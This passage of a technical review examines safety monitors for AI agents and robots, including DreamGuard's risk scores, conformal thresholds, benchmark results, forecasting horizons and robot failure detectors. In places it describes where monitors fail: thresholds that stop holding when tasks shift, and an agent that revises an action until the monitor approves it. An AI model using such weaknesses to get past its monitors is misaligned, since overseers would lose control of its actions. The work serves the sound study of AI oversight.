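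DreamGuard first learns to predict the numerical encoding of the next observation, using recorded runs that need no safety labels. It then learns the two scores from runs in which the first hazardous step is marked.

### Labels that fade with distance

The immediate-hazard score has a simple training label: 1 for a hazardous step and 0 for any other. Earlier steps are harder to label, because opening a file three steps before a leak is neither harmful nor irrelevant. If $d$ is the number of steps left before the first hazardous step, the label for the prefix-risk score is

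$$y^{\text{pre}} = \begin{cases} 1 & d = 0 \\ e^{-(d-1)/\rho} & 1 \le d \le K \\ 0 & d > K \end{cases}$$

Every step of a safe run gets 0. Lin and colleagues use $K = 3$ and $\rho = 1.5$, which gives these labels:

| Steps before the hazard | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $e^{0}$ | 1 |
| 2 | $e^{-1/1.5}$ | 0.51 |
| 3 | $e^{-2/1.5}$ | 0.26 |
| 5 | Beyond the cut-off | 0 |

Without the cut-off, the label five steps before the hazard would be 0.07. In the Python example, the harmful replacement happens at step 6, and downloading the other version at step 5 also gets a label of 1.

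A network trained on these labels learns their average over similar situations, so its score is not a probability of harm. A score of 0.26 could mean that harm is certain in three steps, or that there is a 26% chance of harm at the next step and no chance after that. An operator can't work out the probability or the lead time from the score.

### Pass, hold or block

Early signs of risk are weak, so DreamGuard smooths the prefix-risk score in two ways. One is a running average, $p^{\text{ema}}_t = \beta p^{\text{ema}}_{t-1} + (1-\beta)p^{\text{pre}}_t$, in which old scores gradually lose weight. The other, $p^{\text{win}}_t$, is the plain average of the last few scores. A rule called noisy-or combines both with the immediate-hazard score. With equal weights of 1, it is

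$$S_t = 1 - (1-p^{\text{haz}}_t)(1-p^{\text{ema}}_t)(1-p^{\text{win}}_t)$$

DreamGuard blocks the action if $p^{\text{haz}}_t$ reaches one threshold, holds it if $S_t$ reaches another, and otherwise lets it pass. Blocks and holds both stop the action, but a hold indicates weaker evidence or risk that has built up over several steps.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, the window covers three steps, and the thresholds are 0.9 for a block and 0.8 for a hold.

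| Step | Immediate hazard | Prefix risk | Running average | Window average | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.29 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.81 | Hold |

None of the scores at step 4 is above 0.7, but their combined score exceeds the threshold. The combined score isn't a probability, because both averages use the same prefix-risk scores and so count the same evidence twice.

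### Setting the thresholds from safe runs

DreamGuard sets its thresholds by split conformal calibration, a statistical method that works whatever the scores mean. It takes $n$ safe runs that played no part in training, finds the highest combined score in each, and sorts these maxima from lowest to highest. The threshold for a hold is the maximum in position

$$k = \min\big(\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\ n\big)$$

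where $\alpha$ is the intended false alarm rate. The threshold for a block comes from the immediate-hazard scores in the same way, with a stricter $\alpha$.

With 50 safe runs and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, $51 \times 0.9 = 45.9$, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest maximum. If a new safe run comes from the same source as the other 50, its maximum is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 51st among them. Five of those ranks are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%.

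The guarantee covers a whole run because the calculation uses each run's highest score. A limit on false alarms per step would be much weaker, because false alarms add up over a run. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, reports this problem. With a target of 5%, calibrating on separate time windows produced an average false alarm rate of 9.8% on machines that ran until they failed. Calibrating on whole runs kept the rate below 5%.

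The guarantee also holds only on average across the sets of safe runs an operator might collect. A formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) implies that, with 50 runs and a 10% target, the true rate typically differs from the target by about four percentage points. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%.

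Ten safe runs are too few for a 5% target, because the formula without its upper limit would select the 11th of ten maxima. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which applies the same method to image generators, sets the threshold to infinity in such cases, so the monitor never raises an alarm. DreamGuard uses the highest of the ten, which gives a false alarm rate of 1/11, or about 9%. Its two thresholds can also raise false alarms on different runs, so the combined rate can be as high as the sum of their targets.

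Above all, the new runs must resemble the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a robot monitor on each run's maximum score, warns that worn hardware or drifting sensors can invalidate the guarantee. A change of tasks can also invalidate it. When Gao calibrated a monitor on some AgentDojo tasks with a 10% false-alarm target and tested it on others, it flagged 18.7% to 20% of the safe cases.

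This method does not limit missed harms, and even a monitor with random scores would satisfy its guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2021) instead uses conformal calibration to limit the share of dangerous situations that occur without an alert. That requires recordings of dangerous situations, which are hard to collect.

### Four benchmarks and one set of thresholds

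Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, the collection of runs that Dhodapkar and Pishori released with their forecaster. They tested it on held-out SafetyDrift runs and, with the same thresholds, on three benchmarks made up mostly of immediate hazards: AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench (which covers several kinds of attack), and ASSE-Security (which includes data leaks and misuse of credentials).

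The six rival monitors were Llama Guard 4, PolicyGuard, GuardAgent, AgentDoG-1.5, SafePred and TRACES. TRACES (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk from the internal representations of a language model that observes the run. For each benchmark, the table compares DreamGuard with the rival that had the highest F1 score.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs flagged | DreamGuard: safe runs flagged | Strongest rival | Rival: unsafe runs flagged | Rival: safe runs flagged |
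|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | TRACES | 96.3% | 33.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | AgentDoG-1.5 | 76.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | PolicyGuard | 54.4% | 1.9% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | PolicyGuard | 85.1% | 32.5% |

DreamGuard transfers fairly well for a monitor trained on one small collection, but its false alarm rate on AgentDojo is eight times its rate on SafetyDrift. AgentDoG-1.5 catches as many unsafe runs on AgentDojo with fewer false alarms. An operator would need to recalibrate DreamGuard on safe runs from their own system, as Lin and colleagues also suggest.

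In the online test, GPT-5.1 acted as the agent and used simulated tools in 100 cases from ASSE-Security. Each monitor could stop actions before they ran. The safety rate is the share of the 48 unsafe cases that ended safely. The utility rate is the share of the 52 harmless tasks that the agent still completed.

| Monitor | Safety rate | Utility rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 72.92% | 90.38% |
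| TS-Guard | 66.67% | 90.38% |
| TRACES | 56.25% | 90.38% |
| SafePred | 41.67% | 67.31% |
| None | 18.75% | 94.23% |

The agent completed 49 harmless tasks without a monitor and 47 with DreamGuard. DreamGuard outperformed TS-Guard, which checks each tool call, by three unsafe cases out of 48. Lin and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but it is too small to rank the two monitors with much confidence. Runs lasted at most six steps, so the test provides little evidence about risk that accumulates slowly.

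The researchers also set $\alpha$ to 0.6 for this test, which would allow false alarms on 60% of safe runs like those used for calibration. The small loss of harmless tasks suggests the calibration target had little to do with the false alarm rate in the new setting.

### Stopping 96.3% of unsafe runs early

Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of SafetyDrift's unsafe runs. A monitor that stopped every run at the start would do at least as well, so this figure means little without the false alarm rate. DreamGuard raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs, so it was not stopping runs indiscriminately. However, the samples may be small, since the percentages are consistent with 26 of 27 unsafe runs and one of 27 safe runs. If so, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 18%.

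DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.63 steps before the hazard, in a collection where runs average 8.3 steps. This is further ahead than its training labels reach, since the prefix-risk label is 0 at four or more steps before the hazard. DreamGuard may have learned signs that appear before the labelled steps. It may also have learned which tasks usually end badly.

The second explanation is plausible because both scores use the task instruction, and the type of task nearly determines the outcome in SafetyDrift. The collection has only 40 tasks, with about nine runs of each. Lin and colleagues kept training and test runs separate but do not report doing the same for tasks, so a test run could have the same instruction as several training runs. Testing on unseen tasks would help distinguish forecasting harm from recognizing familiar tasks.

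Two comparisons are also weaker than they look. Most rivals' early-warning figures are consistent with 31 unsafe runs rather than 27, so the monitors may not have been tested on the same runs. Lin and colleagues left out Dhodapkar and Pishori's lookup table, which gave warnings about as early as DreamGuard and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. With so few test runs, DreamGuard's 3.7% is not clearly better.

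Early interventions were much rarer on ASSE-Security, where DreamGuard stopped 34.8% of unsafe runs before the hazard, with an average lead of 0.61 steps. Any early intervention comes at least one step ahead, so this average must include runs without an early intervention. The lead is small compared with the uncertainty about where the hazard begins, because two human reviewers chose the same first hazardous step in only 79.6% of the runs.

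Lin and colleagues' example of slowly accumulating risk also lacks an early warning. An agent has to update a vulnerable software package. The combined score rises to 0.34 when the agent reads a vulnerability report, then falls to 0.007 one step before the marked hazard, even though the prefix-risk label for that step would be 1. At the hazard, the score jumps to 0.92, and DreamGuard still holds the action in time. However, the action is a request to the public index of Python packages, which many engineers would consider routine.

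Tests with parts of DreamGuard removed give better evidence about the value of its forecast. These are the results on ASSE-Security:

| Version | Unsafe runs flagged | Unsafe runs stopped early | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGuard | 77.2% | 34.8% | 9.8% |
| Scores the present state, not the predicted one | 76.1% | 43.2% | 25.4% |
| No prefix-risk score | 83.4% | 25.8% | 24.9% |
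| No first training stage | 100% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

Predicting the next state hardly changed how many unsafe runs DreamGuard caught, but it cut false alarms by more than half. The version without the first training stage stopped the most unsafe runs early because it stopped almost every run. Some of these differences may reflect how well each version's thresholds transferred from SafetyDrift.

### Predicting from a robot controller's internal state

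DreamGuard builds its own summary of the run, but a trained robot controller already has one, because it compresses what it observes into an internal state before choosing its movements. *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) introduces DILLO, a system that uses this state to predict what the movements will do. Earlier systems simulated the future scene and used a vision-language model, which interprets images, to judge the result. One of these, Forewarn, takes 3.70 seconds per decision. The smaller version of DILLO takes 0.26 seconds on a less powerful graphics card.

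DILLO describes the future, but only in a sentence or two. A language model with 1 or 4 billion parameters receives the controller's internal state and a planned sequence of movements, but no image. It writes what will happen, for example that the gripper will move away from the drawer, and then gives a positive or negative verdict. It learned from a larger model that had access to the actual outcomes, including images and the exact positions of the gripper and objects.

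During a task, the controller proposes five plans and the robot carries out one that gets a positive verdict. If all five verdicts are negative, the robot carries out one of the plans anyway. DILLO therefore chooses among plans but can't stop a dangerous one, and its verdicts are about progress on the task, not harm.

Pappa and colleagues tested DILLO on simulated robot arms and report that it raised the success rate by an average of 9.3 percentage points. That figure matches the average gain when one takes the better of the two model sizes for each task and leaves out LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks on which DILLO did not help. The larger model gained an average of 7.0 points across all eight sets of tasks. The reported verdict accuracy of 91.4% also covers only part of the results. It is the larger model's average on three tasks, and the average over all eight sets is 88.5%.

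For the question of whether a forecast needs words, the most useful results come from versions trained in different ways. These are average success rates over the five LIBERO sets, where the controller alone succeeded 74.7% of the time:

| Version | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full training, with descriptions first | 78.0% | 78.9% |
| Descriptions and verdicts together from the start | 71.6% | 73.5% |
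| Verdicts only | 75.1% | 72.2% |

A small network that used the same internal state but gave only a verdict reached 74.2%, no better than the controller alone, so the internal state and yes-or-no labels were not enough. Learning to describe outcomes helped, but only when training introduced the descriptions before the verdicts.

DreamGuard's results support the same conclusion, although it uses no words. Without the training stage in which it learned to predict observations, it flagged 92% of safe runs. In both systems, a network trained only to recognise danger did poorly, and it improved after learning what actions do, whether through words or numerical predictions.

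### A warning without a reason

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, compared with several seconds for SafePred, so it can check every action without noticeably slowing the agent. But its warning is only a score and a decision. SafePred can advise the agent to create a virtual environment instead of upgrading Python, while DreamGuard can only stop the upgrade, a limitation Lin and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that doesn't know what was wrong may give up on a harmless task or try the same thing in another form.

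False alarms are also harder to fix when the monitor gives no reason. With a written forecast that an email will reach a stranger, a person can check the address and correct the rule, but a score of 0.92 gives them nothing to check. This matters most on unfamiliar tasks, where DreamGuard raises the most false alarms.

However, written reasons are less useful than they appear. DILLO's larger version described only 55% to 71% of movement directions correctly, depending on the task. Even a correct description may have little to do with the decision. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that safety gains could persist when they corrupted the written forecasts.

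In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network to predict whether an agent will fail its task, then built a diagram of 5 to 32 states, on average, from the same data. The diagram retained 91% of the network's ability to rank risky situations above safe ones. In one case, an agent failed to restore a phone's picture messaging. The researchers traced the run through the diagram to find where it diverged from a successful run, and the recorded actions showed that the agent had never changed the phone's network mode. The states have no names, so a person still has to match them to the recorded actions.

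An operator could also run a fast monitor on every action and ask a language model for an explanation only after a warning. That would keep most of the speed, but the explanation would come from a different model and might describe a danger unrelated to the one that raised the score.

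## How quickly do forecasts about software and household agents lose accuracy?

Chen and colleagues decided against rollouts for SafePred partly because errors accumulate over the steps. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step rollout is entirely right 60% of the time and a twenty-step rollout 36% of the time. For a twenty-step rollout to be entirely right 90% of the time, each step would need to be 99.5% accurate.

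*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) measured this loss of accuracy in three simulated worlds. It compared a language model that predicted one state at a time with programs that contained each world's rules. The language model first went wrong at about step 1.4 in one world, step 2 in another and step 11 in the third. None of its 24 twenty-step rollouts was exactly right, while all 24 rollouts from the programs were. A correct program adds no error as the rollout gets longer, but somebody first has to put the environment's rules into a program, which is practical for a small simulation but much less so for the open web.

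In practice, errors are not independent, because a small early mistake can cause larger ones later. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies and concludes that none removes the problem. Errors also cluster at steps whose results are hard to predict, such as a web search, rather than at easy ones such as opening a folder.

A monitor can limit these errors by forecasting again after every real observation, so that they build up only over the forecast's horizon rather than the whole run. This doesn't fix another problem described in the same paper. A planner tends to pick actions whose outcomes the model overestimates, and an agent that keeps revising its proposal until a monitor approves could end up with such an action.

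### One harm, many futures

A monitor can forecast that harm is likely without knowing which harm will occur. Suppose an agent is about to replace the system's Python, and a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of five outcomes: the package manager fails, the firewall stops, the login screen breaks, the backup program crashes, or nothing happens. No single outcome is likely, but the chance of harm is 80%. The general course of events can also stay predictable for longer than the details, as *WorldOracle* (2026) found for video forecasts of robots at work.

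Harm can also depend on one small detail. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) points out that a saved file and an unsaved one may look the same on screen except for one character in the title bar. If the agent then closes the program, a forecast that got only that character wrong could lead to the wrong verdict about whether the user will lose work. One wrong letter in an email address can matter in the same way.

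Measuring how well a monitor can foresee harm therefore requires a test in which forecasters predict the harm itself. A general score for how closely a forecast matches reality doesn't measure this.

### Two benchmarks with ordinary requests

Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on recorded runs from two benchmarks. In both, users make ordinary requests, and the danger comes from how the agent carries them out.

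*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced HarnessAudit, the benchmark for digital work. A harness is the software around a language model that runs its tools and passes messages between agents. The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, health care, legal compliance and software engineering. Its rules cover which tools each agent may use, which files and records it may open, and what information it may share. An average task has 55 entries that each pair an agent with a tool, and about half of them forbid the agent to use that tool. The tasks also contain decoys, such as records that look relevant but are off limits. After the run, an audit program checks logs that the agents could not see or change.

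Agents committed more violations as they took more actions. All ten configurations that Liu and colleagues tested followed the rules on files and records less well than the rules on tools or on sharing information. The typical mistake was to use a sensible tool on the wrong record. This makes forecasting harder, because the forecaster has to predict which customer the agent will look up, not just that it will look one up.

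Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the household benchmark, *IS-Bench*, from 161 scenarios in simulated homes. The agent receives pictures from several cameras and chooses among 18 basic actions, such as opening a cabinet or placing an object on a surface. The reference plans take 2 to 15 actions.

The scenarios contain 388 safety risks. The agent has to do something before a risky action in 24.2% of them, such as wiping a stained plate before putting an apple on it, and something afterwards in the other 75.8%, such as turning off the stove. The agents that Lu and colleagues tested in 2025 completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely. A forecaster in this setting often has to predict an omission, which is hard to assign to one step because the agent could still turn off the stove at any point before the run ends.

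### Judging an action the agent has not yet proposed

Zhao and colleagues gave language models the first part of a recorded run, the action the agent was about to take, and some safety rules. The models judged whether a particular action in the run would be risky, listed the rules it would break, and gave a reason. The correct answers came from the rest of the recording.

At horizon 1, the model judged the proposed action itself, as a single-action monitor does. The longest horizon was 6 in HarnessAudit (the fifth action after the proposed one) and 3 in IS-Bench (the second action after it).

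Seven models made forecasts, five on each benchmark. GPT-5.6-Terra, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.5-27B made them for both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate software environments, made forecasts only for HarnessAudit, and GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemini-3.7-Flash only for IS-Bench.

The researchers varied the information about rules available to the models. Some forecasts used the full rules for the task, and others used rules extracted from a separate set of training examples. On IS-Bench, another version used only general advice about household safety. The researchers also compared direct forecasts with rollouts, which they call iterative forecasts.

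For several models, recall fell sharply after horizon 1, and so did risk consistency, which measures whether the model identified at least one of the rules that the action broke. Zhao and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

The most detailed results are for Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit. Its recall was highest at horizon 1 in all four combinations of rules and forecasting method, though in several of them it rose again at some later horizons. At horizon 6 with the full rules, iterative forecasts were more accurate overall than direct ones but caught fewer risky actions.

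The decline had exceptions. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed fairly stable when it made direct forecasts, and some models' curves recovered at later horizons on IS-Bench. Which forecasting method did better depended on the model, the measure and the horizon, so the results don't settle whether rollouts or direct judgements work better for safety. But they give no reason to use rollouts by default.

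### High accuracy with most harms missed

Overall accuracy often held up while recall fell. This can happen because most actions are safe, so a model that rarely warns is still usually right. For example, if 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 actions are risky, a model that never warns is 95% accurate but misses all 50.

| Monitor | Risky actions flagged | Safe actions flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
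|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95.0% | 0% | None to measure |
| Rarely warns | 10 of 50 | 5 of 950 | 95.5% | 20% | 67% |
| Often warns | 40 of 50 | 100 of 950 | 89.0% | 80% | 29% |

The most accurate monitor misses four out of five risky actions, while the one that catches most of them is the least accurate because its 100 false alarms outweigh the 30 extra risks it finds. Which is preferable depends on how serious a missed harm is compared with a false alarm, but accuracy counts them equally.

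Zhao and colleagues found that some of the less accurate models had steadier recall across horizons, while some of the more accurate ones missed more risks. High accuracy with weak recall was especially common on IS-Bench when the models had only general advice or extracted rules. Access to the full rules could improve recall without producing the highest accuracy. The models therefore probably missed some harms because they lacked information about what counted as a violation, not because they failed to predict events.

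### What the scoring does to the results

The experiment tested forecasts of whether one exact later action would be risky, while an operator usually wants to know whether any harm will occur by then. Suppose a model predicts that an agent will publish private data in its fourth action, and the agent does so in its third. This counts as a miss at horizon 3 and a false alarm at horizon 4. But the forecast still warned the operator before the leak, so in such cases the exact-step score understates how useful a forecast is.

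The same scoring can also be too generous. If an agent breaks a rule in its first action and again in its sixth, a model that flags the sixth gets credit for a long-range forecast, although harm has already begun. The scores would also change for a purely statistical reason if the question were whether harm occurs by a given step rather than at that step. If each action independently has a 5% chance of being risky, at least one of six will be risky about 26% of the time, so a random warning would be right far more often.

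The set of cases also changes with the horizon. A point near the end of a run has no fifth later action, so it counts at horizon 1 but not at horizon 6. The long-horizon scores therefore come from earlier parts of runs and from longer runs. If those cases are easier or harder to judge, the scores might look better or worse as a result.

Using a single recorded continuation matters more, because an agent in the same situation might have continued differently, and a sensible forecast can be wrong about the recorded run. Suppose 30 of 100 runs end in a leak. Shortly before the leak, 25 runs have a 90% chance of leaking and 75 have a 10% chance. A forecaster that knows these chances and flags the 25 will catch 75% of the leaks on average. Several steps earlier, all 100 runs look the same, with a 30% chance each. The most accurate yes-or-no forecast is then "no" for every run, which is right in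 70 runs but has a recall of zero.

This forecaster knows the exact probabilities in both cases, yet its recall drops from 75% to zero. Some of the decline in the experiment may likewise come from agents that are hard to predict rather than from poor judgement by the models. Accuracy can also overstate a model's judgement, because a model that overlooks a real 30% danger is scored as correct whenever the agent happens to avoid it.

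A better test would restart the agent many times from the same point, count how often harm followed, and compare that share with a predicted probability. This would require more computation, but it would distinguish inaccurate forecasts from unlikely outcomes. Until somebody does this, the experiment is good evidence that language models' yes-or-no forecasts are less reliable for events after the proposed action, but weaker evidence of how quickly the models' ability to estimate risk declines.

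### Replaying imagined runs in a real environment

Studies of world models test predictions of the environment rather than predictions of harm. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict what happens next in five text-based environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (science experiments), TextWorld (adventure games), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (calls to software tools).

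They first measured how often the predicted response matched the real one exactly. Then they let various agents attempt whole tasks inside the world model, replayed the agents' actions in the real environment, and calculated a consistency ratio:

$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate when the agent works in the real environment}}$$

A ratio of 1 means agents lose nothing by planning in the imagined environment. The trained model in the table is Qwen2.5-7B, and the ratios are averages over seven agents.

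| Environment | One step right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | One step right, trained model | Consistency ratio, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | Not tested |

The TextWorld results show why exact accuracy can understate how useful a model's forecasts are. If each step has a 70.6% chance of matching exactly, all ten steps of a sequence would match only 3% of the time. Yet the replayed actions succeeded almost as often as actions chosen in the real game. This is partly because the exact measure counts different wording for the same situation as an error, and partly because a plan can succeed even if the model gets irrelevant details wrong.

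WebShop is harder because the world model has to invent search results. When Li and colleagues started the rollout from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. This suggests that a monitor should wait for the search results before making a long forecast, if the search itself is harmless.

In the household tests, the world model had information that a monitor in a real home would not normally have. ALFWorld and SciWorld gave it a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent has not yet found, such as the contents of a closed drawer. All the ratios also measure task success, so a rollout could leave out a fire hazard and still get a perfect score.

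Forecasts were less reliable for weaker agents. With GPT-4o-mini, the ratio was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which came from the more capable GPT-4o and included few of the odd actions that weaker agents take. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, training on runs from four different agents instead of one raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. A monitor trained only on competent runs may therefore make its worst forecasts when the agent starts to behave strangely.

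Li and colleagues also used the world model to check one irreversible action, paying for a purchase in WebShop. Before an agent paid, the world model predicted whether the purchase would meet the user's request. If it predicted a mismatch, the agent kept shopping. With up to four checks, the success rate rose from 29.4% to 33.9% for GPT-4o and from 61% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Allowing more checks did not reliably help, and with up to 50, Claude's rate was 62%. Forecasting a single step can prevent some mistakes, though the gain for most agents was modest.

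### One observation ahead in seven kinds of software

Newer models still have trouble with single steps in realistic software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds of environment: tool servers, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers.

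In their benchmark, a language model predicts only the next observation, given the true history of the run. Another language model compares the prediction with what happened and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The combined score runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Overall | Software engineering | Terminal | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 58.7 | 68.5 | 57.7 | 37.8 |
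| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 53.7 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.6 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 35.1 |

Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities. Models could often produce a response with the correct format and a plausible style but the wrong facts. This is a problem for a safety monitor because whether the next action does harm may depend on facts such as what a file contains or who owns an account.

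The overall score is an average rating, not a share of correct predictions, so 0.587 doesn't belong in the compounding formula. The benchmark also doesn't test rollouts, because every prediction starts from a true history, as it would for a monitor that looks one step ahead and then waits for the real result.

Training raised scores considerably. The smaller version of Qwen-AgentWorld, with 35 billion parameters, scored 56.4, compared with 47.7 for the model it was built from. Zuo and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone, and its score on web search rose from 20.2 to 32.0. Such training might also explain why Qwen-AgentWorld's recall held up in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but that evidence comes from one model on one benchmark, and the comparison did not isolate the effect of its training.

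### Few measurements beyond one step

The label "long-horizon" can be misleading for a world model. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a web simulator that can take in up to 30 turns of history, while several earlier models used only the latest page. A longer memory should help the simulator stay consistent, but it doesn't measure how accurate a forecast is 30 steps later.

*PatchWorld* (2026) tested world models written as program code on five-step forecasts in text environments, feeding each prediction into the next. By the fifth step, the best model scored 0.58 on a measure of word overlap between the predicted and real text, where 1 is a perfect match. The test supplied the agent's true actions at every step. A monitor would have to predict those as well, so its forecasts would probably lose accuracy faster.

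Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine to Act*, trained an image model to draw the phone screen that follows each action. Visual errors can accumulate over its rollouts, so another model checks each step and discards those with a low score. Because the image model receives a written description of what should change on each screen, its rollouts show how well it can draw the changes but not how well it would predict them without help.

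An operator also can't assume that the model with the best one-step score will be the best at forecasting further ahead. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a simple navigation task. When the goal was far away, planning with either of the two versions that had the lowest one-step error worked worse than taking random actions. The versions also differed in how much history they used, which might explain the result, and three versions are too few to establish a general rule.

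### Supported horizons in each setting

The table gives a judgement, based on the evidence, of how many steps ahead forecasts can be relied on. The proposed action is step 1, as in Zhao and colleagues' numbering.

| Setting | Supported horizon | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Office work and other digital workflows | Step 1; steps 2 to 6 only as a weak signal | Recall falls for several models after step 1 |
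| Simulated homes, seen through cameras | Step 1; steps 2 and 3 only as a weak signal | Results vary between models, and the test stops at step 3 |
| Text-based household and science tasks | Whole tasks, with a world model trained on that environment | The tests measure success, not harm |
| Online shopping and web search | Step 1, or further once real search results are available | Models can't reliably invent the results |
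| Terminals, coding and software tools | Step 1 | The main benchmark tests only one observation |
| Phones | Step 1 | The available rollouts test drawing, not foresight |
| Small worlds with a correct program of their rules | At least 20 steps | Few real environments have such a program |

A weak signal might still justify asking the agent to check an address, for example, but not halting the task. DreamGuard and SafetyDrift gave their first warnings an average of more than three steps before the harm, a range at which language models' forecasts are already unreliable. But the type of task largely determined how those runs ended, so the lead times don't show that anyone can reliably predict what an agent will do four steps ahead.

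These limits apply most directly to harm that depends on the agent's later choices. To foresee a leak three steps away, a forecaster has to predict that the agent will open the wrong file, copy from it and send the copy. But the Python upgrade will break the package manager no matter what the agent does in between, so a forecaster doesn't need to predict those steps.

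## How far ahead can robot and vehicle failures be predicted?

Some physical harms also follow no matter what the agent does next. Once a robot lets go of a cup above a stone floor, the cup will fall and probably break, and the time of impact is easy to calculate. Most physical forecasts are harder because they depend on how accurately the sensors measure the situation, whether objects are about to touch, and what people decide to do.

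### What a better sensor adds

Some prediction errors grow in proportion to time. If a sensor's reading of another car's speed is off by 0.5 m/s, the car's predicted position will be off by one metre after two seconds. A monitor that can tolerate an error of one metre can therefore predict two seconds ahead. A sensor ten times as accurate would extend this to 20 seconds, provided the other car keeps its speed.

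In unstable systems, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is $\delta_0$ and the growth rate is $\lambda$, the error after $t$ seconds is about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. Setting this equal to the largest tolerable error, $\Delta$, gives the usable horizon:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

For a thin 30-centimetre rod balanced on its end, $\lambda$ is about 7 per second. Suppose a monitor can tolerate an error of 10 degrees in the rod's predicted tilt.

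| Error in the measured tilt | Tolerated error divided by initial error | Usable horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 100 | 0.66 s |
| 0.01° | 1,000 | 0.99 s |
| 0.001° | 10,000 | 1.32 s |

Each tenfold improvement in sensor accuracy adds $\ln(10)/7$, or 0.33 seconds, to the horizon, however accurate the sensor already is. Doubling the first horizon requires a sensor 100 times as accurate. In a slower system with a growth rate of 1 per second, a tenfold improvement would add 2.3 seconds.

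On contact, a small error can change the outcome almost immediately. A gripper a few millimetres off centre may push a cup away instead of closing around it. The formula doesn't describe this jump because it assumes that errors grow smoothly. A forecast may be little better than a guess while the arm is still approaching, but it can be quite accurate just before the fingers close.

Better measurements help least in predicting other people's choices. A sensor can measure a car's position and speed perfectly and still not show whether the driver is about to brake.

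### Predicting a failure or noticing one

Most monitors for learned robot controllers look for failure at a task, such as a dropped object or a missed grasp. Some of these failures cause no damage and only waste time. Papers use "prediction" and "detection" loosely. An alarm that comes early in a run may still come after the mistake, because a simulated robot that has dropped something often carries on until the time limit.

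Agia, Sinha and colleagues say in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) that their monitor, Sentinel, detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. The controllers they tested plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. One half of Sentinel, called STAC, raises an alarm when the overlapping parts differ too much over the run. The other half uses a vision-language model to check from video whether the task is progressing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but too slow when an object is falling.

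*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs and raises an alarm when a new run looks unusual. In the published examples, it raised alarms when a gripper lost hold of an object, when a hammer slipped as one arm passed it to another, and when an attempt to fold a towel failed. The best version took about 0.04 seconds per check, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC.

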